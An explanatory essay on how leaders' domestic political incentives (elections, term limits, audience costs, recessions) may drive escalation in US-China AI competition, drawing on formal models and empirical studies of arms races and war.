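# Domestic Politics, Leaders and Hasty Escalation in AI Competition Between States

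## What is the risk, and what do its terms mean?

Governments compete over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because they expect it to bring military and economic power. Their leaders also have other interests, such as winning the next election or keeping a reputation for toughness. Political scientists have long studied whether such interests, or a leader's temperament, lead states to arm and threaten more than their safety requires. The rivalry between the United States and China now raises the same question about AI.

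In September 2026 US President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). Twelve days later the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). If the president is the only guardrail, the outcome depends almost entirely on one person's judgement and on what that person stands to gain at home. A working channel gives officials on both sides someone to call before a bad judgement becomes an order.

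### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military or strategic capability in response to each other. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, pointed out that many peacetime build-ups are not arms races because they are not responses to a rival. A government may expand its forces to help industry or reduce unemployment, and the growth of the US Navy in the 1880s and 1890s apparently had nothing to do with any other power's fleet. A build-up with domestic motives can still start a race, because a rival sees the ships and has to guess why they were built. It may respond to a programme meant to keep shipyards busy by building ships of its own.

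The usual explanation for why it would answer is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that states, unlike householders who put bars on their windows, can seldom protect themselves without alarming others. Between the world wars, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, whatever British ministers intended.

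Jervis explained the problem with Rousseau's Stag Hunt. If all the hunters keep their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Applied to states, the first choice of each is for everyone to disarm. Its second choice is to be armed while others are not, its third is for everyone to arm, and its last is to be the only one disarmed. States may not reach the outcome they all prefer, because each has to trust the others. One reason for distrust that Jervis listed is that another hunter "might not be able to control his impulses if he saw a rabbit". Temperament is therefore already part of the theory, and a state that faces a leader with a reputation for rashness has some reason to arm even if that leader never does anything rash.

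### The steps of escalation

Escalation is a step that makes a rivalry more intense or dangerous. In AI competition, these steps include, roughly from least to most serious, harsher rhetoric and bigger budgets, looser safety rules, export controls and retaliation, faster military deployment, sabotage, and attack.

Rhetoric and budgets are the easiest forms of escalation. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this recommendation as a sign that many Americans think a race has already started. That belief easily leads to looser safety rules. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes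 how Trump, in one of his first acts in office, rescinded the basic safety reporting duties that President Biden had placed on AI companies. The administration then published an action plan, "Winning the Race", that called for removing barriers to innovation.

Export controls are rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to a rival. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces how Washington first restricted particular firms, then widened the controls to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and technical support. A country can retaliate against these controls, or against other trade measures, by restricting different goods. In 2025 China responded to US tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, and ABC News reported that this cut supplies to other countries too.

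The chip controls also show how one step can give both sides reasons to take another. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compared official reactions to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls. US officials took R1's success as evidence that the controls leaked, which gave them a reason to add more. China's state news agency wrote that the controls had failed and had only forced Chinese firms to innovate on their own.

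The danger becomes more direct when states deploy AI in their militaries. A racing state accepts more risk from its AI systems in order to move faster. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI into a range of military systems, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it.

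Examples of the first four steps come from the public record. For sabotage and attack, Rendall and colleagues and Arbel and Tokson offer warnings. Sabotage here means covert damage to a rival's AI systems or the networks around them. Rendall and colleagues worry that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's clandestine cyberattack had already compromised it. Arbel and Tokson describe the last step, in which a state might prefer to strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, because it believes, even wrongly, that its rival is about to acquire a weapon able to neutralise its defences. This would be a preventive attack, meaning one intended to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against AI far beyond human ability. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unfounded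 fear of a first strike could still make states quick to attack.

A state that takes one step does not automatically take the next, and the steps carry different risks. Dropping a safety test mainly raises the chance of an accident, which could be as severe as people losing control of the technology altogether. Putting AI into weapons and command systems mainly shortens the time available for decisions in a crisis.

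### Calculated and impulsive escalation

A leader may escalate because they expect to gain from it at home. Suppose a president trailing in the polls spends six weeks with advisers choosing the chip restriction that voters will like best, and announces it a month before the election. This is calculated escalation. The expected gain, whether in votes, office, party support or donations, is a domestic political incentive.

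Suppose the president hears on the evening news that a Chinese laboratory has overtaken the American ones, and before midnight orders the armed forces to put an untested system into service. The order, which may not win any votes, is an impulsive decision, meaning that the president made it quickly, on an immediate reaction and without the usual review.

A mandatory delay of a day or two might well stop the midnight order, but it would not stop the chip restriction, which has already had six weeks of meetings. Stopping the restriction would require changing what the president gains from it.

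Some decisions have both causes. A leader who answers an insult within the hour, partly from temper and partly because supporters like the speed, skips review and gains politically from doing so. Other decisions have neither cause. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to extend a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and it recommended building. As Jervis observes, its author never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which biased the whole analysis. The reasoning did not depend on voters or temper. This was a sober staff paper, which suggests that review alone may not prevent needless escalation.

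Outsiders often cannot tell the causes apart. According to Scribner, Trump's post about the strong and smart president was the third time in three days that he had pushed back against calls for AI safety rules. Either irritation or campaigning could explain the repetition.

### Rational and suboptimal arming

Whether a build-up is a mistake depends on more than the leader's motive. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, judged build-ups by whether arming is the state's best way to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. If the state's international situation requires arms, arming is its best policy even if it provokes a war. A build-up that fits the situation badly lowers the state's own security. Glaser called this suboptimal arming and held that such races make war unnecessarily likely.

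By that standard, a vain leader who is watching the polls may still arm rationally if the threat is real, while a selfless leader may arm suboptimally by mistake. To judge whether domestic politics was to blame in a given case, a reader can ask whether a leader with secure office and the same intelligence about the threat would have made the same decision. This comparison removes the electoral motive and avoids judging the decision by information that emerged only later.

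The American debate over the hydrogen bomb shows why the test must be applied carefully. According to Jervis, opponents of a crash programme believed the US margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Its advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Two leaders with nothing to fear from voters could have read the same reports and disagreed in the same way, so a decision to go ahead would not by itself be evidence of electioneering.

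The test of asking what a secure leader would have done has two further problems. First, a rash leader who cannot lose an election is still rash, so an impulsive decision is better compared with what the same leader would have decided after a night's sleep and the usual review. The second problem is worse, because politics may already have distorted the intelligence. Officials who know what a leader wants to hear may engage in threat inflation, presenting a rival as stronger or closer to a breakthrough than the evidence shows. A secure leader who read the same intelligence would make the same choice, and the test would wrongly indicate that domestic politics was not to blame.

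### Could rivalry explain all of it?

Many students of international relations would doubt that any of this is needed. In *Why I Don't Study Arms Races*, Saideman writes that his immediate reaction to an article on Indo-Pacific countries acquiring submarines was to invoke the security dilemma. On this view, states race because they fear each other, and would do so under almost any leader.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* models the argument mathematically with two states that would each rather not arm unless the other does. Each also thinks there is a small chance that the other would arm regardless, so a state that only slightly prefers restraint arms as insurance. Its rival can foresee this, which makes arming seem more likely and leads a somewhat more reluctant state to arm too. This reasoning repeats until, in the model's only equilibrium, an arms race occurs with probability one, however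 small the initial suspicion was. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) likewise model how hostility between rivals and the laggard's capability affect when states deploy a technology before learning to limit its risks. When hostility is moderate, the laggard holds back from the risky technology unless it catches up.

These models show that a race can happen without domestic politics, but the first leaves room for domestic politics to affect the outcome. In that model, when the two states can talk beforehand and the chance that either would arm regardless is low enough, there is also an equilibrium in which the probability of a race falls close to zero. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on how likely each government thinks the other is to arm regardless, and a leader who wins applause by promising to race makes the other government think it more likely. In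 Jervis's account, pressure from a military-industrial complex makes cooperation harder, while urgent domestic needs that compete for the same money make a state behave as though it were safer.

Evidence could at least partly separate the two explanations. Escalation driven by rivalry should follow the rival's tests, deployments and purchases, while escalation driven by domestic politics should cluster around elections and scandals even when the rival has done nothing new. A sharp turn in policy after a change of leader would also be hard to attribute to the rivalry, since the rival has stayed the same. A state that arms purely from fear should slow down once it has good reason to think its rival is holding back, though a state that carries on may simply disbelieve what it hears. The best evidence is usually the record of what officials told each other in private, but little of that record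 for decisions made in 2025 and 2026 is likely to be public for years.

Agreement between political parties is weaker evidence of a threat than it seems. Arbel and Tokson quote both Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, on the need to stay ahead of China. Their agreement might mean that the threat is obvious to everyone, but it might also mean that both parties are competing for the same voters.

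### Is it an arms race at all?

Arbel and Tokson argue that "race" is the wrong word for AI competition because the competition has no finish line. That is a good objection to the slogan about winning, but a weak one to the term "arms race", since Huntington's definition never required a finish line. Their better argument is that, because advances leak, a country that speeds up its own AI development may also speed up its rival's, whereas building battleships faster did not build the rival's battleships. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own four months later.

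Companies rather than governments build the leading American AI systems, which complicates the question of who is racing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the companies and the state are less separate than they look. The Pentagon has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, and when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at Go, Chinese military researchers linked the company's abilities to those of the United States more broadly.

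*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, makes the most careful case for the label "arms race". It distinguishes three kinds of race. Conventional races are over weapons that forces can deploy. Latent races are over the resources behind those weapons, such as chips, computing power and talent. Existential races are those that governments describe as necessary for the survival of the nation or the regime. The thesis argues that US-Chinese competition has features of all three but is mainly latent, and it associates latent races most closely with paths to war.

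The two sides are partly talking about different things. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads have lasted for decades in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips. Models leak more easily than the ability to make advanced chips, so "arms race" describes the contest over hardware much better than the contest over models.

Calling AI competition an "arms race" does not settle how worried to be about it. Huntington thought races for better weapons were less likely to end in war than races for more weapons, and AI competition is largely a race for better ones. However, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that arms races are most dangerous between existing rivals, as in this case, though it also suggests that "AI arms race" may be the wrong name. The Chicago thesis defends the label but agrees with Liu and Widder that using it helps to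 bring the race about, because officials invoke a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof of the race.

The term "arms race" fits superintelligence worst. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to it. If only one state is racing, there is no arms race, though that state may start one. The White House said after the September summit that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An American official who speaks of leading in superintelligence may therefore mean only ordinary AI, such as chatbots.

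## Why would a leader escalate when the country stands to lose?

War and arms races waste money and lives, so two governments should usually be able to find a bargain that leaves both countries better off than a fight would. One reason they fail is that leaders do the bargaining, and a leader may gain from a step that does the country more harm than good. Economists call it an agency problem when the person who decides has different interests from the people who bear the results. In the main explanations of how this problem leads to escalation, leaders act out of calculation rather than impulse.

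### Political bias

The economists Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War* (2007), modelled two countries deciding whether to fight. War costs each country a fraction C of its own wealth, whoever wins. The winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth, and p is the probability that the leader's own side wins. Political bias, B, is the leader's share of the gains of war divided by their share of its costs. A leader with a B of 1 faces the same trade-off as the country does. If the two countries are equally wealthy, war pays the leader when

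B × p × G > C + (1 − p) × G

The left side is the expected gain, weighted by the leader's bias. The right side is the cost of fighting plus the expected loss from defeat.

Suppose two countries, each with wealth of 100, are equally likely to win a war. War costs each country 10 percent of its wealth (C = 0.1), and the winner takes 30 percent of the loser's (G = 0.3). Each country's expected loss is 10 plus half of 30, or 25, and its expected gain is half of 30, or 15. War would leave it 10 worse off on average, so an unbiased leader stays at peace. But a leader who owns 1 percent of the country's wealth and would get 2 percent of anything it captured has an expected loss of 0.25 and an expected gain of 0.30, and so expects to profit from war. B, the leader's share of the gains divided by the leader's share of the country's wealth, is 2 in this case. War becomes profitable for the leader when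 B exceeds 0.25/0.15, or about 1.67.

According to Jackson and Morelli, a leader may gain not only money but also personal recognition, power, business for friends, and the easier re-election that some leaders expect in wartime.

A rival can sometimes avoid war by paying a biased leader's country. In the example, the leader's net gain from war is 0.05. A payment of 2.5 to the country would match it, since the leader gets 2 percent of that too. A rival with an unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, so any payment between 2.5 and 10 would be acceptable to both leaders. Jackson and Morelli proved that two unbiased leaders can always find such a deal, provided whoever takes the payment then keeps the peace. If both leaders are biased enough, no payment works.

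Peace can be hard to keep after a payment, because the payment can strengthen the country that receives it. In one example, a payment of 10 raises the recipient's chance of victory from one half to three quarters, and the recipient attacks anyway. A payment of 8 barely changes the odds and prevents the war. A state that sold advanced chips to a rival to calm it might run into the same problem.

Voters may deliberately choose a biased leader to gain bargaining power. If G rises to 0.4, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 can extract a payment of 10 from a country whose leader is unbiased. Each country would therefore like to be the only one led by a hawk, because if both are, they fight. Choosing a hawk is more dangerous when nobody knows the stakes in advance. The leader with a bias of 3 accepts a payment if G turns out to be 0.4 but goes to war if it turns out to be 0.6, because the leader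 then demands more than the rival will pay. The stakes in AI are far harder to estimate than in this example, so a country that picks a hawk to strengthen its bargaining position may well end up in a conflict it did not want.

This theory is hard to apply because nobody can observe B directly, and inferring it from the fact that a leader escalated would be circular. Blaming political bias for a particular decision therefore requires separate evidence of what the leader expected to gain. B can also fall below 1. Jackson and Morelli note that a democratic leader who would lose office after a defeat may give the costs of war too much weight, in which case domestic politics makes the leader more cautious than the country.

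The model is also about wars fought for spoils, whereas most escalation over AI stops well short of war. It applies best to cases where a leader would get most of the credit for a technological lead while everyone shared the risk of an accident.

### Short horizons

A government that breaks an understanding with a rival gains an advantage before the rival retaliates. A leader who expects to leave office before the retaliation comes may care only about the advantage.

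Suppose two governments are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, deciding each year whether to hold back or escalate. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one escalates, it gets 5 and the other gets less than 1 (the exact figure does not affect the calculation). If both escalate, each gets 1. Each government holds back until the other escalates, and from then on escalates every year.

How much a leader cares about next year relative to this year is d, the leader's patience (which economists express as a discount factor) multiplied by the chance of still being in office. Permanent restraint is worth 3 every year, or 3/(1 − d) in total. Escalating is worth 5 this year and 1 in every year after, or 5 + d/(1 − d) in total. Restraint is at least as good as escalation when d is 0.5 or more.

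With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 90% chance of surviving each year in office, d is 0.81. Restraint is then worth about 15.8 and escalation about 9.3. If the chance of survival drops to 50%, d is 0.45 and escalation is worth slightly more than restraint, about 5.8 compared with 5.5.

The apparent conclusion that insecure leaders are dangerous depends heavily on two assumptions in the example: that nothing the leader does affects their chance of staying in office, and that the leader stops caring about the country on the day they leave.

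Conconi and Sahuguet (2009), in *Policymakers' horizon and the sustainability of international cooperation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They showed that the wish for re-election can discipline policymakers, so cooperation is easier to sustain between politicians with renewable terms than between those who never leave office. In an earlier version, *Reelection Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, they found that the best cooperative outcome lasts only if policymakers can run for re-election.

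*Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2015) applies the idea to war and peace. It assumes that voters are more likely to re-elect a leader who keeps the peace, and that each term in office is worth Z to the leader. With the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the paper's formulas imply that an autocrat who cannot lose office holds back if their discount factor is at least 0.5. If voters always re-elect a peaceful leader and always dismiss an aggressive one, the threshold for a democratic leader falls to 2/(4 + Z), which is 0.4 when office is worth 1. A leader in a final term cannot be re-elected, so their threshold is 0.5, the same as the autocrat's.

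In this model, a rival punishes the country rather than its leader, so a successor inherits the retaliation. Leaders also still care how the country fares after they leave office. A final-term leader with a discount factor of 0.9 therefore still holds back from escalating, unlike the leader in the simple example who had an even chance of losing office. If rivals forgave each new leader, an outgoing president could break an agreement without exposing the next one to retaliation.

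Two countries stay at peace only if both leaders hold back, so peace depends on the less restrained leader. By this reasoning, neither an American president in a second term nor a Chinese leader who faces no competitive election has an electoral reason for restraint, although either may be patient enough to hold back without one.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that voters reward peace. If they instead always re-elect a leader who escalates and always dismiss one who holds back, the same formula gives a threshold of 2/(4 − Z). When office is worth 1, the leader needs a discount factor of at least two thirds to hold back. When it is worth 2 or more, no amount of patience is enough. Conconi and Sahuguet found that when voters judge mainly by recent events, policymakers may collude to get re-elected, and term limits may then help cooperation. Theory alone cannot settle whether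 elections encourage or discourage escalation, so answering that question requires statistics on how leaders behave near elections.

The model also requires each side to see what the other has done. That is reasonable for a tariff or a chip ban, which governments announce, but much less so for a secret programme to train a military AI system. A leader might hope to take the 5 from such a programme without the rival noticing for some time.

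### Gambling for resurrection and diversionary conflict

Some leaders expect to lose office unless something changes. In 1994 the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke analysed the risks such leaders take, under the name "gambling for resurrection". Voters can remove a failed leader only once, so a leader who already expects to be removed bears little of any further loss but might be saved by a lucky success.

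Suppose voters will remove a president unless there is good news before the election. Under a cautious policy, the country is no better or worse off, and the president loses office. A reckless policy has a 20% chance of making the country better off by 10 units and an 80% chance of making it worse off by 10. The country loses 6 units on average, but the president's chance of staying in office rises from zero to 20%. A president with a comfortable lead would reject the same gamble, because failure could lose them the election. Similarly, a leader who is losing a war may keep fighting because peace on the current terms would end their career.

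Diversionary conflict is conflict that a leader starts or escalates to distract the public from trouble at home. Napoleon III, an insecure ruler who fought several wars, is a common example. Unlike a leader who gambles on winning, a leader seeking a diversion does not need a victory, or at least not immediately. It may be enough for the public to rally behind the leader for a few months and stop talking about prices or a scandal.

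The difference matters for AI because the two kinds of leader would want different policies. A leader in trouble who wants a diversion should prefer announcements, such as new export controls or an angry speech about the rival, because they take only a day. A crash programme to build a better model may take years, which is too long for a president facing a vote in the autumn. A leader who wants to gamble might rush an untested system into service and hope for a visible success.

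Both theories require voters to be somewhat gullible. If voters know that desperate leaders pick fights, they should give a leader little credit for one that begins a month before an election, so the leader has little to gain. The rival state can also follow the opinion polls and may avoid a confrontation until the election is over, which leaves the leader without a dispute to escalate.

The gamble is attractive because the most a leader expects to lose personally is their office. But a nuclear war, or an AI accident severe enough to endanger everyone, would threaten the leader too. Gambling for resurrection therefore explains moderately dangerous steps better than steps that risk catastrophe, unless the leader fails to see how bad the worst outcome could be.

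### Audience costs

A leader may also escalate because the audience cost of retreating has become too high. An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. In the model, audience costs grow the longer the public confrontation lasts.

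Suppose a leader would lose 6 units by going to war and 2 by conceding at the start. If each further public step adds 2 to the loss from conceding, that loss reaches 8 after three steps. The leader would have conceded at the start but now prefers to fight, even though what is in dispute is worth no more than before.

Audience costs can also prevent wars. If withdrawing a threat would hurt a leader politically, making it is good evidence that the leader means it, so each side can learn whether the other would fight. In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience, typically a democracy, is less likely to back down. The danger comes when both leaders commit themselves publicly before either has learned how determined the other is. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager 2011) estimated how much a president loses by backing down compared with every other option in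 a crisis. Backing down can lose a president so much more approval than fighting that some would rather fight a war they will not win.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, found hardly any sign of this mechanism in crises since 1945. Leaders seldom make threats clear enough to trap themselves. They warn of grave consequences without specifying what, when or in response to which act, so they can still back down. When they do, they can justify it by citing new information. The Reagan administration, for example, dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there.

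Snyder and Borghard also argue that the public cares more about the policy than about whether the leader kept their word. They could not find a clear case that would challenge this, in which a public opposed the use of force but punished its leader for threatening it and not following through. In the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain and France confronted each other over the upper Nile, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, seemed to commit himself by publishing his hard-line diplomatic letters. But the British public was already furious at France and hard-liners in his cabinet were already pressing him, which explains both why he published the letters and why he refused to yield.

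Defenders of the theory reply that leaders avoid threats they might have to withdraw, so the largest audience costs never appear in the historical record. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and historians can see what happened to those leaders afterwards. Survey experiments give Fearon's theory more support. Respondents disapprove of hypothetical leaders who don't carry out their threats, though a survey may make the broken threat much more obvious than the news would.

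Voters may also have reason to punish a leader who backs down even if they do not value consistency. In the model of *Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost*, voters who choose the best way to control their leaders always punish one who starts a crisis and then backs down. This discourages leaders from starting crises they do not mean to finish. It is less clear whether it also pushes them into war, because voters punish backing down more than fighting only under some conditions, which depend on the costs of war and the situation before the crisis.

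Presidents seem to know that publicity is risky. Baum (2004), in *Going Private*, argued that when the stakes are modest they tend to handle a crisis out of the public eye, unless they are confident of success in a fight. According to *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), a country may accept a fairly large audience cost if it expects the resulting peace to last, but not for a brief pause. That is discouraging for AI, because a settlement reached this year may no longer suit either side once the next generation of models arrives.

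Snyder and Borghard make a good case against the narrow theory that the public punishes leaders for backing down from threats, but they don't refute the broader theory that a hawkish public can punish a leader for looking weak even when the leader has made no threat. This is probably the greater danger in AI competition. A promise to win the AI race is too vague for anyone to show that a president broke it, but a president who relaxed chip controls against the wishes of a hawkish party might still be punished.

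The rival may not recognise that a leader's threats are driven by domestic politics. Snyder and Borghard draw on psychological research showing that people see an opponent as more united than it is, and attribute its behaviour to character when it is responding to pressure. If officials in Beijing make these mistakes, they may take a threat aimed at American voters as a statement of American intentions, and prepare accordingly.

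### Hostility and safety in an AI race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled the trade-off between speed and safety in AI. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

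A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e stands for enmity and ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Consider a team that knows nobody's capability, not even its own. If it cuts its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level s times the enmity e, because the difference matters only if the AI works. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which in a race of n equal teams happens with probability 1/n. The team stops cutting when the benefit equals the cost:

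s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. With two teams and μ at 1, an enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 1 and no risk of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.5 and half of such races end in disaster. With five teams at that level of enmity, safety is 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with μ at 1:

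| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Greater enmity makes the outcome worse in every case. More surprisingly, safety is highest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. Its safety level is the capability gap between them divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so halving the gap does as much harm as doubling the enmity. If officials exaggerate how close a rival is and the leader believes them, safety should fall about as much as if the rival really were that close.

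The players in this model are teams, with no voters, parties or elections. Treating domestic pressure as extra enmity is an interpretation that Armstrong and colleagues do not make. On this interpretation, a president who expects to lose office if China wins the race has more to fear from a Chinese success than the country does, and so behaves as though enmity (e) were higher. For example, if the country places a rival's success halfway between its own success and a disaster, e is 0.5. If the president would find it as bad as a disaster, e is 1, and the safety level in the two-team example drops by half.

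Domestic pressure can also make a leader more cautious. In the model, enmity (e) measures how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster. If voters would blame the president so harshly for a disaster that its value to the president fell from 0 to −1, a rival's success would again lie halfway between the best outcome and the worst. The president would then act as though e were 0.5 and return to full safety. The effect of domestic pressure therefore depends on whether the president expects more blame for losing the race or for causing an accident.

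The model's weakest assumption is probably that the first team to finish takes everything. Arbel and Tokson's objection that AI competition has no finish line applies here, since a team that can catch up next year has much less reason to gamble on safety now. Armstrong and colleagues also gave every team the same enmity, though they suggested that a refined version could let it vary. A study of one leader under pressure and another who is secure would need that change. In a later model of the same problem by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, the effect of hostility depends on how far behind the laggard is.

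## Do elections make governments more or less likely to escalate?

Over the past two hundred years, democracies have entered fewer wars shortly before elections than shortly after them. That suggests elections restrain leaders, but other evidence suggests the opposite. First-term American presidents have started more foreign conflicts after a recession began, and White House tapes and memoirs show that presidents have timed wartime decisions to suit elections.

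### The timing of wars

*Election Cycles and War* (Gaubatz, 1991) compared when democracies got into wars with where they stood in their electoral cycles, and found a "discernible" relationship. Gaubatz's later book, *Elections and War*, reports significantly fewer wars in the run-up to elections than at other times.

This kind of count can't show whether an election prevented a war or only postponed it. If a prime minister who wants to attack in March waits until after a vote in May, there is one fewer war before the election and one more after it, but the total is the same. Gaubatz's finding that wars are relatively common early in the election cycle fits postponement at least as well as prevention.

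The count also includes wars that democracies entered regardless of which side wanted them. Rival governments follow election campaigns too, and *Elections and War* argues that they try not to improve a hawkish candidate's chances. Democracies may therefore enter fewer wars before elections partly because their rivals are more cautious then.

### Leaders who cannot run again

Term limits allow a better test because a leader whom the constitution bars from running again, known as a lame duck, has no election of their own to fear. If elections restrain leaders, lame ducks should get into more conflicts.

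Conconi and colleagues built their model of elections and peace to explain results like these, which they had published in 2014. Using data on 177 countries from 1816 to 2001, they estimated how likely two countries were to have a militarised dispute in a given year. Such disputes range from threats and shows of force to war. They controlled for distance, shared borders, alliances, the military balance and whether either country was a major power.

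| Pair of countries | Chance of a dispute in a year |
|---|---|
| Two democracies without term limits | 0.16% |
| Two democracies, at least one leader in a first term with one more allowed | 0.24% |
| Two democracies, at least one lame duck | 0.53% |
| Two autocracies | 0.57% |
| One democracy and one autocracy | 0.63% |

Two democracies are about three times as likely to have a dispute when one leader is a lame duck as they are without term limits. Their likelihood of a dispute is then not statistically different from that of two autocracies, so the usual peace between democracies disappears.

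Countries with term limits may differ from other democracies in ways that the controls miss. Comparing first terms with last terms is more convincing because the constitution stays the same, but second-term leaders have also been in office longer and won one more election, and either could make them bolder. Disputes between democracies are also rare, so the estimate for lame ducks is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 0.3% to 0.75%.

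According to Conconi and colleagues, *War and the Reelection Motive* (Zeigler and colleagues, 2013) covered 48 democracies with term limits between 1976 and 2000, and found that lame ducks started more disputes than leaders who could run again. Conconi and colleagues also describe work by Haynes, who examined disputes that presidential democracies had started since the Second World War. Haynes found that the targets of lame-duck presidents were more likely to resist, because they doubted that the president would follow through. A lame duck's threat may therefore prolong a dispute that it would have ended when the president could still run again.

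These results give little reason to think that elections make a dispute between the United States and China less likely. A democracy and an autocracy are no less likely to have a dispute than two autocracies. Conconi and colleagues explain this with a model that assumes one unrestrained leader is enough to cause a dispute. Their estimates do not show whether such a pair is more likely to have a dispute when the democracy's leader is in a final term, as Trump is.

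### Recessions and diversionary conflict

Hess and Orphanides (*War Politics*, 1995) found that the United States started foreign conflicts significantly more often after the onset of a recession in a president's first term than at other times. They suggested that a president with a poor economic record may start a war to show voters skill as a war leader. A president with a good economy has no need to, since voters will assume that the incumbent would fight a war about as well as the challenger. A 2004 Marginal Revolution post, also titled *War Politics*, called the article one of the most controversial the *American Economic Review* had ever published.

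The evidence is thin because it comes from one country. Even if most presidents face a recession in their first term, there are few cases, so a handful of episodes can determine the result. A correlation in timing also does not show what any president intended. For example, a foreign government might have grown bolder because it expected a country in recession to avoid a fight.

In a second article, *Economic Conditions, Elections, and the Magnitude of Foreign Conflicts* (2001), Hess and Orphanides asked how large such conflicts would be. They reasoned that a president who cares about the country as well as re-election would choose a small conflict, which can display leadership without doing the country too much harm. American data from the Cold War fitted this prediction.

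Zeigler and colleagues found that recessions made leaders more likely to start conflicts, but only if those leaders could run again. This fits a diversionary motive, since leaders who cannot run again gain much less from distracting voters. The wish for re-election therefore seems to restrain leaders in ordinary times but make them more likely to start conflicts during recessions. This helps to explain why studies of diversion disagree, since a study that averages good years with bad ones, or leaders who can run again with those who cannot, could find either effect or none.

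Rivals' behaviour can also make a diversionary motive hard to detect in the statistics. *Political cycles in public expenditure* (Bove, Efthyvoulou and Navas, 2017) cites an argument by the political scientist Benjamin Fordham that states may avoid conflict with a government in trouble at home. Suppose a rival normally gives a president 20 pretexts for a fight, and the president takes up five. In a recession the rival is more careful and gives only ten, but the president still takes up five. The number of clashes is the same, although the president has become twice as ready to fight. A weak statistical link between recessions and conflict is therefore poor evidence that leaders lack a diversionary motive.

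Avoidance of this kind protects against clashes that need two sides, such as an encounter between Chinese and American ships during a campaign, but China cannot use it to stop a president from announcing new export controls. Diversion can also be peaceful. Bove and colleagues note that leaders can gain at home by settling a difficult international issue, so a president who wants to distract voters from prices might prefer a summit to a quarrel.

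### Military budgets before elections

An arms race depends on military budgets as well as wars, and most recent evidence suggests that elections lower those budgets slightly. Bove and colleagues studied 22 wealthy democracies between 1988 and 2009. They argued that voters in peacetime prefer pensions and health care to weapons, while politicians of every party want more military spending than voters do, partly for prestige. Governments facing an election therefore move money to social programmes to show that they share voters' priorities.

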